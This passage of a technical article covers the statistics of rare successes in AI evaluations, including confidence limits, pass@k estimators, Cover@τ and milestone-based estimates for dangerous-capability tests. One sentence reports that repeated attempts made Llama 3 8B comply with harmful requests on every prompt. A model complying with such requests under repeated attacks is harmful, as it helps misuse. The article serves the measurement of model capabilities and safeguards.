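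After 100 failures the rule gives 3%, and the exact value is 2.95%. After 20 failures it gives 15%, and the exact value is 13.9%. The approximation is always slightly too high, which is the safer error when claiming that a model cannot do something. The table gives 3.62% for the Clopper–Pearson limit because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side, which raises the rule's numerator from 3 to about 3.7.

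The rule also gives the number of failures needed to support a safety claim. To claim that a success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success. To claim that it is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000. If one attempt succeeds, the 1% claim needs 473 attempts in total, provided that the evaluator planned for that possibility from the start. Running this many attempts is feasible for short questions, but hardly for tasks on which each attempt takes hours.

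### More attempts or more items

So far each item has had one attempt. An evaluator with time for 1,000 attempts could give the model 1,000 items once each or 100 items ten times each, depending on the question they want to answer.

Milletarì and Kundu distinguish a model's expected score on the exact items in a test from how it would do on tasks of that kind in general. More attempts at the same items can settle the expected score. General performance would remain uncertain even if we knew the model's success probability on every item in the test, because other items might be easier or harder.

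For the general question, assuming that the items are independent draws from the relevant population of tasks, they derive this formula, which Miller had also given:

variance of the score = (between-item variance + mean within-item variance) / number of items

The between-item variance measures how much the success probability differs from item to item. The within-item variance is the noise in one item's observed success rate, p(1 − p) divided by the number of attempts at that item, where p is its success probability. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding attempts per item shrinks only the within-item term. If the question is about these exact items, the between-item term drops out.

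Take a model that has a 60% chance of success on one item in twenty and no chance on the rest, so that its average rate is 3%. The between-item variance is 0.0171, and the mean within-item variance for a single attempt is 0.012. For a test whose items match this mix, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Design | For these exact items | For tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 attempt each | 1.10 | 1.71 |
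| 100 items, 10 attempts each | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 items, 1 attempt each | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Increasing the number of attempts tenfold cuts the standard error for the general question by only about a fifth, while increasing the number of items tenfold cuts it by more than two thirds.

The common mistake is to pool all the attempts and treat them as separate items. For the second design, pooling gives a standard error of 0.54 points, but the correct figure for tasks in general is 1.35. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the pooled standard error was 2.5 points and the correct one was 7.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that analysts often overlook that attempts are nested within tasks.

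The remedy is to calculate each item's success rate first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those rates across items. If only two or three items have any successes, that standard error is unreliable too, for the same reason the usual interval fails near zero.

How much repetition helps depends on the model and the test. Miller works through a case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one attempt per item, two attempts cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Repetition doesn't reduce the variance at all if the model always passes some items and always fails the rest. If the model has the same 3% chance on every item, an extra attempt reduces the variance as much as an extra item does.

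In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between items contributed about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls first on new questions and then on new wordings of the prompt. Accuracy was about 84%, so the 80% share may not apply to a test that the model almost always fails. *Beyond statistical significance* similarly reports that differences between whole tasks may account for most of the uncertainty in a leaderboard average.

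Repeated attempts at the same items can reveal rare successes that a single attempt misses, a benefit the standard error doesn't capture. If a model fails all 100 items once each, the rule of three limits its average success rate to about 3%, but its rate on any single item could be much higher. A model that solves one item 90% of the time will still fail it in one run out of ten. Adding new items would not reveal this ability, so the evaluator has to repeat the same ones. To find out whether a model can ever do a specific dangerous task, an evaluator needs to test it on that task repeatedly.

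Dividing repeated attempts unevenly can also narrow the interval for a fixed test more efficiently than an even split. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that builds the interval from disagreements between runs of the same task. The comparison used stored results from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration. The method's intervals were narrower on average than those of a uniform baseline for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of about 31%.

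#### Related items

Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. Results within a group tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

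Low scores are especially sensitive to related questions. If three successes out of 100 are all on translations of one problem, the evidence is closer to one success than to three. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small question sets, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group of related questions reached the stated coverage.

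#### Why less randomness is no remedy

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next piece of text, to remove the noise between attempts. In his example of a true/false test, the model's chance of a right answer at the normal setting is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

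Setting the temperature to zero can hide rare successes as well as add variance to the score. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions in a single step, giving the right answer 3% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. It would score 3% on average at the normal temperature and exactly 0% at temperature zero.

### How honest counts can mislead

An interval can be wrong even if the evaluator counts every success correctly and uses a suitable formula. These formulas assume that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance and did not choose which result to report after seeing the results.

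#### The best of many models

Suppose 20 models take a test of 100 items, and none of them can solve anything. Each has a guessing floor of 1%. The chance that a given model gets 4 or more items right is about 1.8%, so 4 successes from a model chosen in advance would be a surprise. If the models guess independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 gets there is:

1 − (1 − 0.0184)^20 ≈ 31%

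The best of the 20 models scores about 3.2% on average. If it gets 4 right, its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, which excludes the 1% floor. A reader who sees only this model's result would conclude it beats guessing. The interval would be valid for a model picked beforehand, but this one was picked because its score was high.

One remedy is to raise the threshold from 4 successes to 6, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 20 models below 5%. A threshold of 5 would leave that chance at about 6.6%. Taking the best of many prompts creates the same problem, which Yauney and Mimno's baseline addresses.

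A simpler remedy is to test the top-scoring model again on new items. If it was only lucky, it has a 1.8% chance of scoring 4 or more a second time. A second run on the same items is weaker evidence, because a model that tends to repeat its guesses will tend to repeat the lucky ones too.

As with prompts, the correction requires counting every model tested, including those with unpublished results. Messing cites evidence that developers have gamed a public leaderboard by reporting the best of several candidate models.

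#### Stopping at the first success

Evaluators who want to know whether a task is possible at all may run a model until it succeeds once and then stop. If the first success comes on attempt N, it is tempting to report a rate of 1/N. This estimate is far too high on average. Each possible value 1/n occurs with probability p(1 − p)^(n − 1), and adding up the products gives:

average of 1/N = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

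With p = 1%, the average of the estimate 1/N is about 4.65%. (The match with the guessing floor of Humanity's Last Exam is a coincidence.) The average waiting time is 100 attempts, but early successes raise the average estimate. The model succeeds within 20 attempts about 18% of the time, and each of those runs gives an estimate of 5% or more. A success on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%.

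The best remedy is to fix the number of attempts beforehand and run all of them, regardless of the results. An evaluator who has already stopped at the first success can treat it as showing that an accepted answer is possible, then estimate the rate from a fixed number of new attempts.

The evaluator can also decide in advance to stop at a later success, such as the fifth, in which case the estimate 4/(N − 1) is correct on average. For a run that ended at the first success, the interval is wide but still valid. Its lower limit is 1 − 0.975^(1/N), and its upper limit, calculated from the N − 1 failures, is 1 − 0.025^(1/(N − 1)). If N = 20, the interval runs from 0.13% to 17.6%, which includes the true rate of 1% even though the estimate is 5%.

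### Rates too small to observe

If a model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, any affordable test will usually record no successes. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed two indirect methods for evaluating AI agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps.

#### The milestone method

The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each step, with the earlier steps already done, and measures how often it completes that step. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of these rates.

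Suppose a task has three steps, each with a 10% success rate once the previous ones are complete. The success rate for the whole task is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. In 300 attempts at the whole task, the agent would have a 74% chance of never succeeding, and the standard error of the estimate would be 0.18 percentage points. With 100 attempts at each step, the agent would succeed about ten times per step, and the standard error of the product would be about 0.05 percentage points.

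Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, show that the product of the step success rates never has a larger variance than the direct estimate from whole-task attempts, if each step gets as many attempts as the whole task would. They then tested whether the product is also accurate, using ten tasks with a strict sequence of steps, such as fixing a program and using its output in a calculation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each step. For the later steps, the agent continued from one of its own successful runs of the previous step.

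The team graded the whole-task attempts in two ways. When an attempt had to give the right value at every milestone, in order, the observed success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval of the milestone estimate for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer had to be right, the observed rate fell outside the interval for seven, and the milestone estimate was too low in all seven.

| Task | Every milestone right, in order | Final answer right | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
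|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

Højmark and colleagues attribute the gap to successful routes that don't pass through the chosen milestones. Grading only the final answer would also count lucky answers, which may explain some of the gap.

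These results provide little evidence of how well the method works for rare successes, which it is meant to estimate. The agent succeeded at least 20% of the time on nine of the ten tasks, often enough to measure its success rate directly. The exception was the agent script task, which was also the only miss under strict grading. The agent completed every milestone of that task in one of 100 attempts. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that result is 0.03% to 5.45%, which includes the milestone estimate of 0.1%. The three correct final answers are stronger evidence that the estimate was too low, since their interval starts at 0.62%.

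#### Help from an expert

For tasks where the agent fails even a single step, Phuong and colleagues suggested letting a human expert choose among the agent's proposals. At each step the agent generates several actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and the expert takes the first one that would make progress. Taking the action at rank i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so more help lowers the estimate.

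This factor is at most 1/2, even when the agent's first proposal is good and nearly all the others would have worked too, so easy steps lower the estimate as if they were hard. On the doubling task, the agent only had to submit 1 and then keep doubling it, for eight submissions in total. Eight factors of 1/2 give 0.4%, which matches the expert estimate in the table, but the agent succeeded 96% of the time. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates. Højmark and colleagues consider it unreliable for safety decisions.

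#### What a record of failures can support

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be inferred when an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. It reanalyses a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The original analysis put the chance of completing the whole task in one trial below 1 in 2,700.

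That figure is for a single trial, but an agent in use may try again many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task stays at or below 1%. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. The same 40 failures support a limit of 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

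Both limits assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Neither the original test nor the reanalysis checks this assumption. It could fail if the agent reaches a milestone by a route that makes the next step easier than it was from the state the evaluator prepared.

Successes at different milestones may also share a cause. Suppose an agent has the right idea in 10% of its runs. It passes both milestones of a task in those runs and neither in the rest. If each test of the second milestone starts a fresh run from a state the evaluator prepared, the agent has the right idea in only 10% of those runs too. The measured rate is then 10% for each milestone, and the product of the two rates is 1%, but the agent completes the task in 10% of full runs.

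## What pass@k measures when successes are rare

An evaluator who gives each item many attempts can report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over items. If one attempt at an item succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For that item:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the ordinary expected score. If each attempt at an item succeeds with probability p, pass@k is close to kp while kp is small, so an item with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a pass@10 of about 1%. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% on every item where p is above zero.

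Models with the same expected score can have very different pass@k values. On a 100-item test, a model with a 3% chance of passing each item has a pass@100 of about 95%, while a model that always passes the same three items and never passes the rest stays at 3% for every k.

Pass@k is common in tests of programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. On one problem shown in the paper, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts.

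A pass@k score describes what a model can do for someone who can recognise a right answer. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k attempts. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of 100 attempts by a further-trained version of Codex passed the unit tests. When the team instead submitted only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, the model solved 44.5%.

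### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to run k attempts at each item and report the share of items with at least one success. Chen and colleagues credit this method to Kulal and colleagues (2019). The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but noisy, because the method reduces each item's k attempts to a single yes or no.

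For their own tests they introduced a better estimator, which has since become standard. The evaluator runs n attempts at an item, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives the pass@k estimator by averaging over groups of k attempts drawn from the n available. Because the attempts are independent, any such group is equivalent to k fresh attempts, so scoring it 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. Averaging over all C(n, k) groups keeps the estimate unbiased and uses all the data. A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, which is true of C(n − c, k) groups.

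For example, if one of five attempts succeeds and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Six of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 40%. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k attempts contains a success, so the estimate is 100%.

The binomial coefficients become enormous for large n, so in practice evaluators compute the fraction as a product of c factors:

C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) = (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(n − c + 1))

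With a single success, only the first factor remains, and the estimate is exactly k/n.

#### Why the obvious shortcut is too low

Putting the observed success rate straight into the definition gives the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is too low on average. The curve (1 − x)^k bends upwards, so underestimating the success rate raises the estimated chance that all k attempts fail by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers that chance. Another way to see the bias is that the plug-in estimate draws k attempts from the n with replacement, so it can pick the same failure several times.

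For an item with p = 1%, the true pass@10 is 9.6%. The plug-in estimate averages 6.3% with 10 attempts and 9.2% with 100. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model and report different results only because one of them ran more attempts. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate remains below the true value on average even when the number of attempts is more than five times k.

#### Why n must be at least k

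No unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when n is below k. Any estimator assigns a value t(c) to each count of successes c. Its average is the sum of t(c) × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c) over all counts, which is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. But pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k. An unbiased estimator would need the two polynomials to be equal at every value of p, which is impossible because their degrees differ.

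The simplest case is one attempt and k = 2. The average of any estimator is then a straight line in p, whereas pass@2 is the curve 2p − p², so the two can match at no more than two values of p. Walder and Karkhanis derive the general result from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov.

The number of attempts behind a published figure is not always obvious. *PythonSaga* (2024), which introduces a programming benchmark, reports that the makers of the code model StarCoder used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid interface. Both numbers give unbiased estimates of pass@1, but the variance from repeated attempts is ten times as large with 20. Twenty attempts would be too few to estimate pass@100.

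### Unbiased does not mean precise

When successes are rare, the estimate for a single item can be almost worthless. The last column below converts the Clopper–Pearson limits for p into limits for pass@10:

| Result on one item | Unbiased estimate of pass@10 | Plug-in estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 100 attempts | 10% | 9.6% | 0.3% to 43% |
| 1 success in 10 attempts | 100% | 65% | 2.5% to 99.7% |

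The second row follows from the definition, though it looks absurd. When n = k, there is only one group of k attempts, and here it contains a success, so the estimate is 100%. If p is 1%, ten attempts give an estimate of 100% about 9.6% of the time and 0% otherwise. The average of these estimates exactly equals the true value, about 9.6%, but no single estimate is close to it. The plug-in estimate of 65% is less extreme but no more trustworthy.

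For large n, Walder and Karkhanis give the variance of the estimate for one item as:

variance ≈ k² × p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n

With p = 1%, k = 10 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 9.1 percentage points, nearly as large as the true pass@10 of 9.6%. The formula can be badly wrong when n is close to k. When n = k, the variance is exactly P(1 − P), where P is the true pass@k. For p = 5% and n = k = 100, the exact standard deviation is 7.7 points, but the formula gives 1.4.

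The variance in the formula is largest at p = 1/(2k). For pass@100 that is 0.5%, so estimates are noisiest for items the model very rarely solves.

Averaging over items reduces this noise. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the worst case for tests of diffusion language models, which fill in text piece by piece in any order. With 128 attempts per item and k = 32, the 95% margin is at most 3.4 points on HumanEval and 7.9 points on a year's 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They recommend setting n, the number of attempts per item, to between two and four times k.

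They add that real margins will be smaller, because p is often exactly zero on hard problems. That is reasonable for a test where the model either can solve a problem or has no chance. It is less reassuring when the claim rests on rare successes, because at k = 32 the margin is widest for an item with p of about 1.6%. The margins also leave out the variance between items, so they apply only to these exact problems.

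### How repeated attempts reward guessing

Pass@k counts every accepted answer, so k attempts give a guesser k chances. If each guess is right with probability g and the guesses are independent, the guessing floor for pass@k is 1 − (1 − g)^k:

| Chance per guess | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options (25%) | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
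| 30 possible answers (3.3%) | 3.3% | 29% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 possible answers (0.1%) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the floor rises from 4.65% for one attempt to roughly 22% for pass@10, with nearly all of it coming from multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

At large k, lucky guesses can outnumber genuine solutions. Suppose a model always solves three of 100 items and guesses on the other 97, with a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt. With one attempt per item, its expected score is 3.1%, nearly all of it from the three items it can solve. At k = 1,000, its pass@k is about 64%, and about 95% of the items counted as solved were solved by lucky guesses. A checker that occasionally accepts wrong answers also inflates pass@k. If a model can solve nothing but the checker accepts 2% of its attempts at each item, pass@100 is about 87%.

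These calculations assume that each guess is independent, so they overstate the floor for models that repeat their mistakes. Raising the temperature reduces this repetition. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a working one. They are also more likely to include a lucky guess. A published pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore describe the same model at different temperatures.

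#### The OMEGA probability problems

Guessing over repeated attempts has become a practical issue because of a dispute about training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, rewarding it for each answer that a program marks as correct. Several teams have found that the trained model scores higher at small k, but that the original, or base, model overtakes it when both get a very large number of attempts. Some researchers concluded that training had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

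Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that, under this reading, lucky guesses can pass for reasoning when the answers are numbers from a small set. Their example is a group of probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The correct answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got every problem right at least once, which is a pass@k of 1.

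Someone guessing uniformly among those 30 values would have a 97% chance of getting each problem right at least once in 100 attempts, and would almost certainly have got all of them right long before 8,192. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the model can solve these problems. It doesn't prove that the model was guessing either, since a model that solved each problem in a few percent of its attempts would get the same score.

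The objection is much weaker for programming, because a model can't produce a working program by picking from 30 candidate answers. Lucky guesses of this kind can't explain Codex's rise from 28.8% to 70.2%, although weak unit tests could have contributed to it. Even when there are few possible answers, guessing matters less if the evaluator checks the reasoning, as a variant called CoT-Pass@k requires. Checking is worthwhile because Fang and colleagues found that a model had used fabricated steps to reach the correct answer to a competition problem about a tetrahedron.

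### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting reliability explicitly with Cover@τ, the share of items on which the model's success probability is at least τ. For example, Cover@0.2 is the share of items that the model solves in at least a fifth of its attempts.

The two earlier models with an expected score of 3% have different Cover@τ curves. The model with a 3% chance of passing each item has a Cover@τ of 100% for every τ up to 3% and zero above that. The model that always passes three items has a Cover@τ of 3% at every threshold above zero. The whole curve shows both the first model's breadth and the second's reliability.

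Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. For one item:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ from 0 to p of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ

The integral adds up the weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) over all the thresholds that the item meets. Averaging over items turns "does this item meet the threshold?" into the share of items that do, so:

pass@k = ∫ from 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ

When k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so the area under the curve is the ordinary expected score. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At k = 100, about 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 3%, and at k = 1,000, about 95% is on thresholds below 0.3%. Pass@1,000 therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds, rather than how often.

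Dragoi and colleagues tested the metric on OMEGA problems that differed from those used in training. On the probability problems, the base model was far ahead at large k and also at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage fell sharply once they required a success rate of 2.5%. Averaged over five kinds of OMEGA problem, two training methods looked almost identical on pass@1 and differed in reliability:

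| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Trained with GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Trained with GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |

#### What a threshold throws away

A threshold removes guesses only if it is higher than the chance of guessing correctly. With 30 equally likely answers, a uniform guesser succeeds 3.3% of the time on every item, so its Cover@0.025 is 100%. If a base model's coverage drops sharply at 2.5% on such problems, it must be guessing some answers more often than others. With four options, the threshold has to exceed 25%, so it also removes any skill that works less often than that.

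Cover@τ measures reliability, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine success. The HumanEval problem that Codex solved in 0.5% of its attempts would fail every threshold above 0.5%, but a program that passes its tests is hard to write by luck. Lucky guesses that come from a consistent preference for one answer pass any threshold, and so do memorised answers.

An experiment by Walder and Karkhanis suggests that discarding rare successes can hurt training. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. With the usual training, which rewards each attempt separately, the model solved only 12% of the training puzzles even once, and its pass@1 on new puzzles was 2.0%. When they instead rewarded groups of attempts for containing a success, using k = 8, those figures were 84% and 26.7%.

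A whole grid has far too many possible answers for blind guessing to explain this. The training evidently built on the occasional right answers. The experiment shows that a success rate near zero can be a poor guide to how far a model is from a usable skill. It doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, since it may have acquired it during training.

Whether to apply a threshold depends on the claim. It makes sense to require a high success rate of a tool that should work on the first try, but not when assessing misuse, because an attacker who can check the results may be satisfied with one success in 1,000 attempts. To judge whether successes were luck, comparing their number with the number expected from guessing is more informative than any fixed rate. If each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, luck would produce three or more successes in 1,000 attempts about 8% of the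 time. If each guess has a one-in-a-billion chance, a single success rules out lucky guessing.

Coverage at low thresholds is also hard to measure. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each item and estimates Cover@0.01 by counting the items with at least one success. An item with p = 0.1% has a 9.5% chance of being counted, although its success rate is only a tenth of the threshold. An item with p = 1.5% meets the threshold but has a 22% chance of failing all 100 attempts.

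### Predicting pass@k beyond n attempts

Attempts cost money, so evaluators would like to run 16 per item and predict what would happen with 1,000. No unbiased estimator exists for this prediction, and *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that, in general, adding more items can't make up for the lack of one.

Their result concerns pooled counts. The evaluator treats the items as random draws from a population, makes n attempts at each, and records what share of the items had no success, one success, and so on. Even with infinitely many items, these shares determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, where p is an item's chance of success on a single attempt. Pass@k for k above n also depends on the averages of higher powers, which these shares generally don't determine.

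One attempt per item (n = 1) reveals only the average success rate. If the evaluator draws each item afresh from the population, the results cannot distinguish the model with a 3% chance on every item from the model with three dependable items, even though their pass@100 values are 95% and 3%. A second attempt at each item would separate these two models, because the dependable one would succeed twice in a row far more often, but other pairs of models would still look alike.

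As n grows, the remaining pairs become subtler but never disappear. Singh and Singh construct a pair of populations that give identical counts from 64 attempts per item. In the first, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of items still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). In the second, the probabilities take only a limited number of values, all above zero, so the unsolved share eventually shrinks exponentially.

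#### How much 16 attempts leave open

To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used public data from Brown and colleagues (2024), with 10,000 attempts at each item of several tests. They treated the success rates in these data as the truth and calculated how much about pass@1,000 would remain undetermined with 16 attempts at each of infinitely many items. The models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3. MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains competitive programming problems.

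| Test and model | Pass@16 | Pass@1,000 in the data | Values compatible with 16 attempts | Highest failure rate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 66.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 183 |
| MATH, 70B | 80.7% | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 2,612 |
| GSM8K, 70B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 2.2 |
| CodeContests, 70B | 15.8% | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 1.5 |

The paper highlights ambiguity factors from 1.5 to over 2,600, which are ratios of failure rates. These matter when the failure rate is important, for example when a "success" is an attack that a safeguard should stop every time. For a model with low scores, the success rate is more relevant, and ranking by the width of its possible range nearly reverses the order. CodeContests has the smallest factor, but its pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, the widest range of the four.

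With 64 attempts per item, the ranges became far narrower. The failure rate was known to within about 3% on MATH and almost exactly on the other two tests. How quickly the ranges narrow depends on the whole distribution of success probabilities. On GSM8K, one item with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts accounted for nearly all the remaining failures, and every other item had a success rate above 20%, so the counts were enough to distinguish the hard item from the rest.

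The problem is worse on real tests, which have a finite number of items. Singh and Singh also give a deliberately cautious 95% interval that uses only the number of items without a success. In simulations based on the CodeContests data, with 16 attempts per item, the typical interval for pass@1,000 ran from about 10% to nearly 100%.

#### The case for forecasting anyway

A forecast can still be good if it adds a correct assumption about the items that almost always fail. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, offer a reason to expect one. Brown and colleagues had found that average success often follows a power law:

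−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and test. The regularity is puzzling because the chance of failing all k attempts on any single item, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law.

How p varies between items explains this. As k grows, the easier items are soon solved, and further progress depends on harder and harder ones. If the density of items near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the exponential curves add up to a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, its converse. Without such a tail, the power law does not hold. For example, repeated attempts to make Llama 3 8B comply with harmful requests succeeded on every prompt within the budget, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law.

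They then used the explanation to forecast, fitting a distribution to the items' success rates and calculating the exponent from that instead of fitting a line to the observed pass@k values. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. On real data from Pythia, a family of small open models, the two methods agreed closely for 128 MATH problems when both used all the attempts.

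The Beta-binomial forecast works similarly. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, fits the two parameters to the observed counts, and calculates pass@k for any k. Singh and Singh fitted it to the counts expected from 64 attempts and compared its predictions with the 10,000-attempt data. For this comparison, they added half a success to each item's count so that items with no successes got a small positive rate.

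| Test and model | Forecast pass@1,000 | Pass@1,000 in the adjusted data |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 91.3% | 93.4% |
| MATH, 70B | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 99.999% | 99.79% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 27.7% | 31.9% |

These predictions of the success rate are respectable, with errors of about four points or less. But the GSM8K forecast badly underestimates the failure rate, by a factor of more than 85 even against the bottom of the uncertainty range, because the beta distribution fitted the many easy items and not the one hard item.

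Both sides can be right, because a good track record is evidence for an assumption that the counts alone can't confirm. Singh and Singh accept forecasts, but ask evaluators to state the model each one assumes. They also ask for direct estimates for k up to n and, for larger k, the range compatible with the counts. The assumption matters most when successes are rare. An item with p = 1% fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so 16 failures barely distinguish it from an impossible item, even though 1,000 attempts would almost certainly solve it.

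On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 items had no success even in 10,000 attempts, so their success rates remain uncertain. Counting those rates as zero gives a pass@1,000 of 28.7%, and the half-success adjustment raises it to about 32%.

A forecast also counts any answer the checker accepts, including guesses. On problems with 30 possible answers, the fitted curve may correctly predict a rise to 100% that comes from guessing alone. An evaluator who can't run 1,000 attempts on every item could run them on a random subset. The estimate would be less precise because it covers fewer items, but it would need no assumption about the shape of the tail, and it would produce actual rare successes to inspect.

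## Whether the reasoning behind a rare success is valid

To judge whether a rare success was a guess, an evaluator can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. A guess has no valid derivation behind it, so reading the successful attempts should separate guessing from competence. This assumes that the chain of thought shows whether the model had a valid derivation, and that the reader, whether a person or a judging model, can recognise one.

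### Guesses and valid derivations

A model that picks a number at random can rarely write steps that lead to it, because a model able to write those steps could usually have solved the problem. One exception is a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a model can guess the root of an equation, substitute it and correctly show that it works. Such a success can still be genuine when there are few candidates, because guessing and checking then also works on altered versions of the problem. Leaked answers are another exception, since a model that remembers an answer can write plausible reasoning towards it.

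It is less safe to infer a guess from a flawed derivation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, print a solution by Qwen2.5-7B as an example of a correct response to a hard competition problem. The problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four things, and how many own exactly two or exactly three of them. It asks how many own all four. The model set up the right equation at once, but an addition error gave it a negative answer. After a different approach also failed, it returned to the same equation:

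900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X

The model then wrote 1,924 for the sum in brackets, which should be 2,024, and 805 for 437 + 468, which should be 905. Both numbers are 100 too small, so the errors cancel and the model got the right answer, 73.

The equation would solve any version of this problem, but the two slips would not usually cancel. A strict reader would fail the solution and a lenient one would pass it, although neither would call it a blind guess. Skipped steps cause similar disagreements. Yue and colleagues print another solution, to a problem in which two three-digit numbers add up to 999. It includes the correct claim that the digits in each column must add up to 9, but omits the reason, which is that no two digits add up to 19.

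### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

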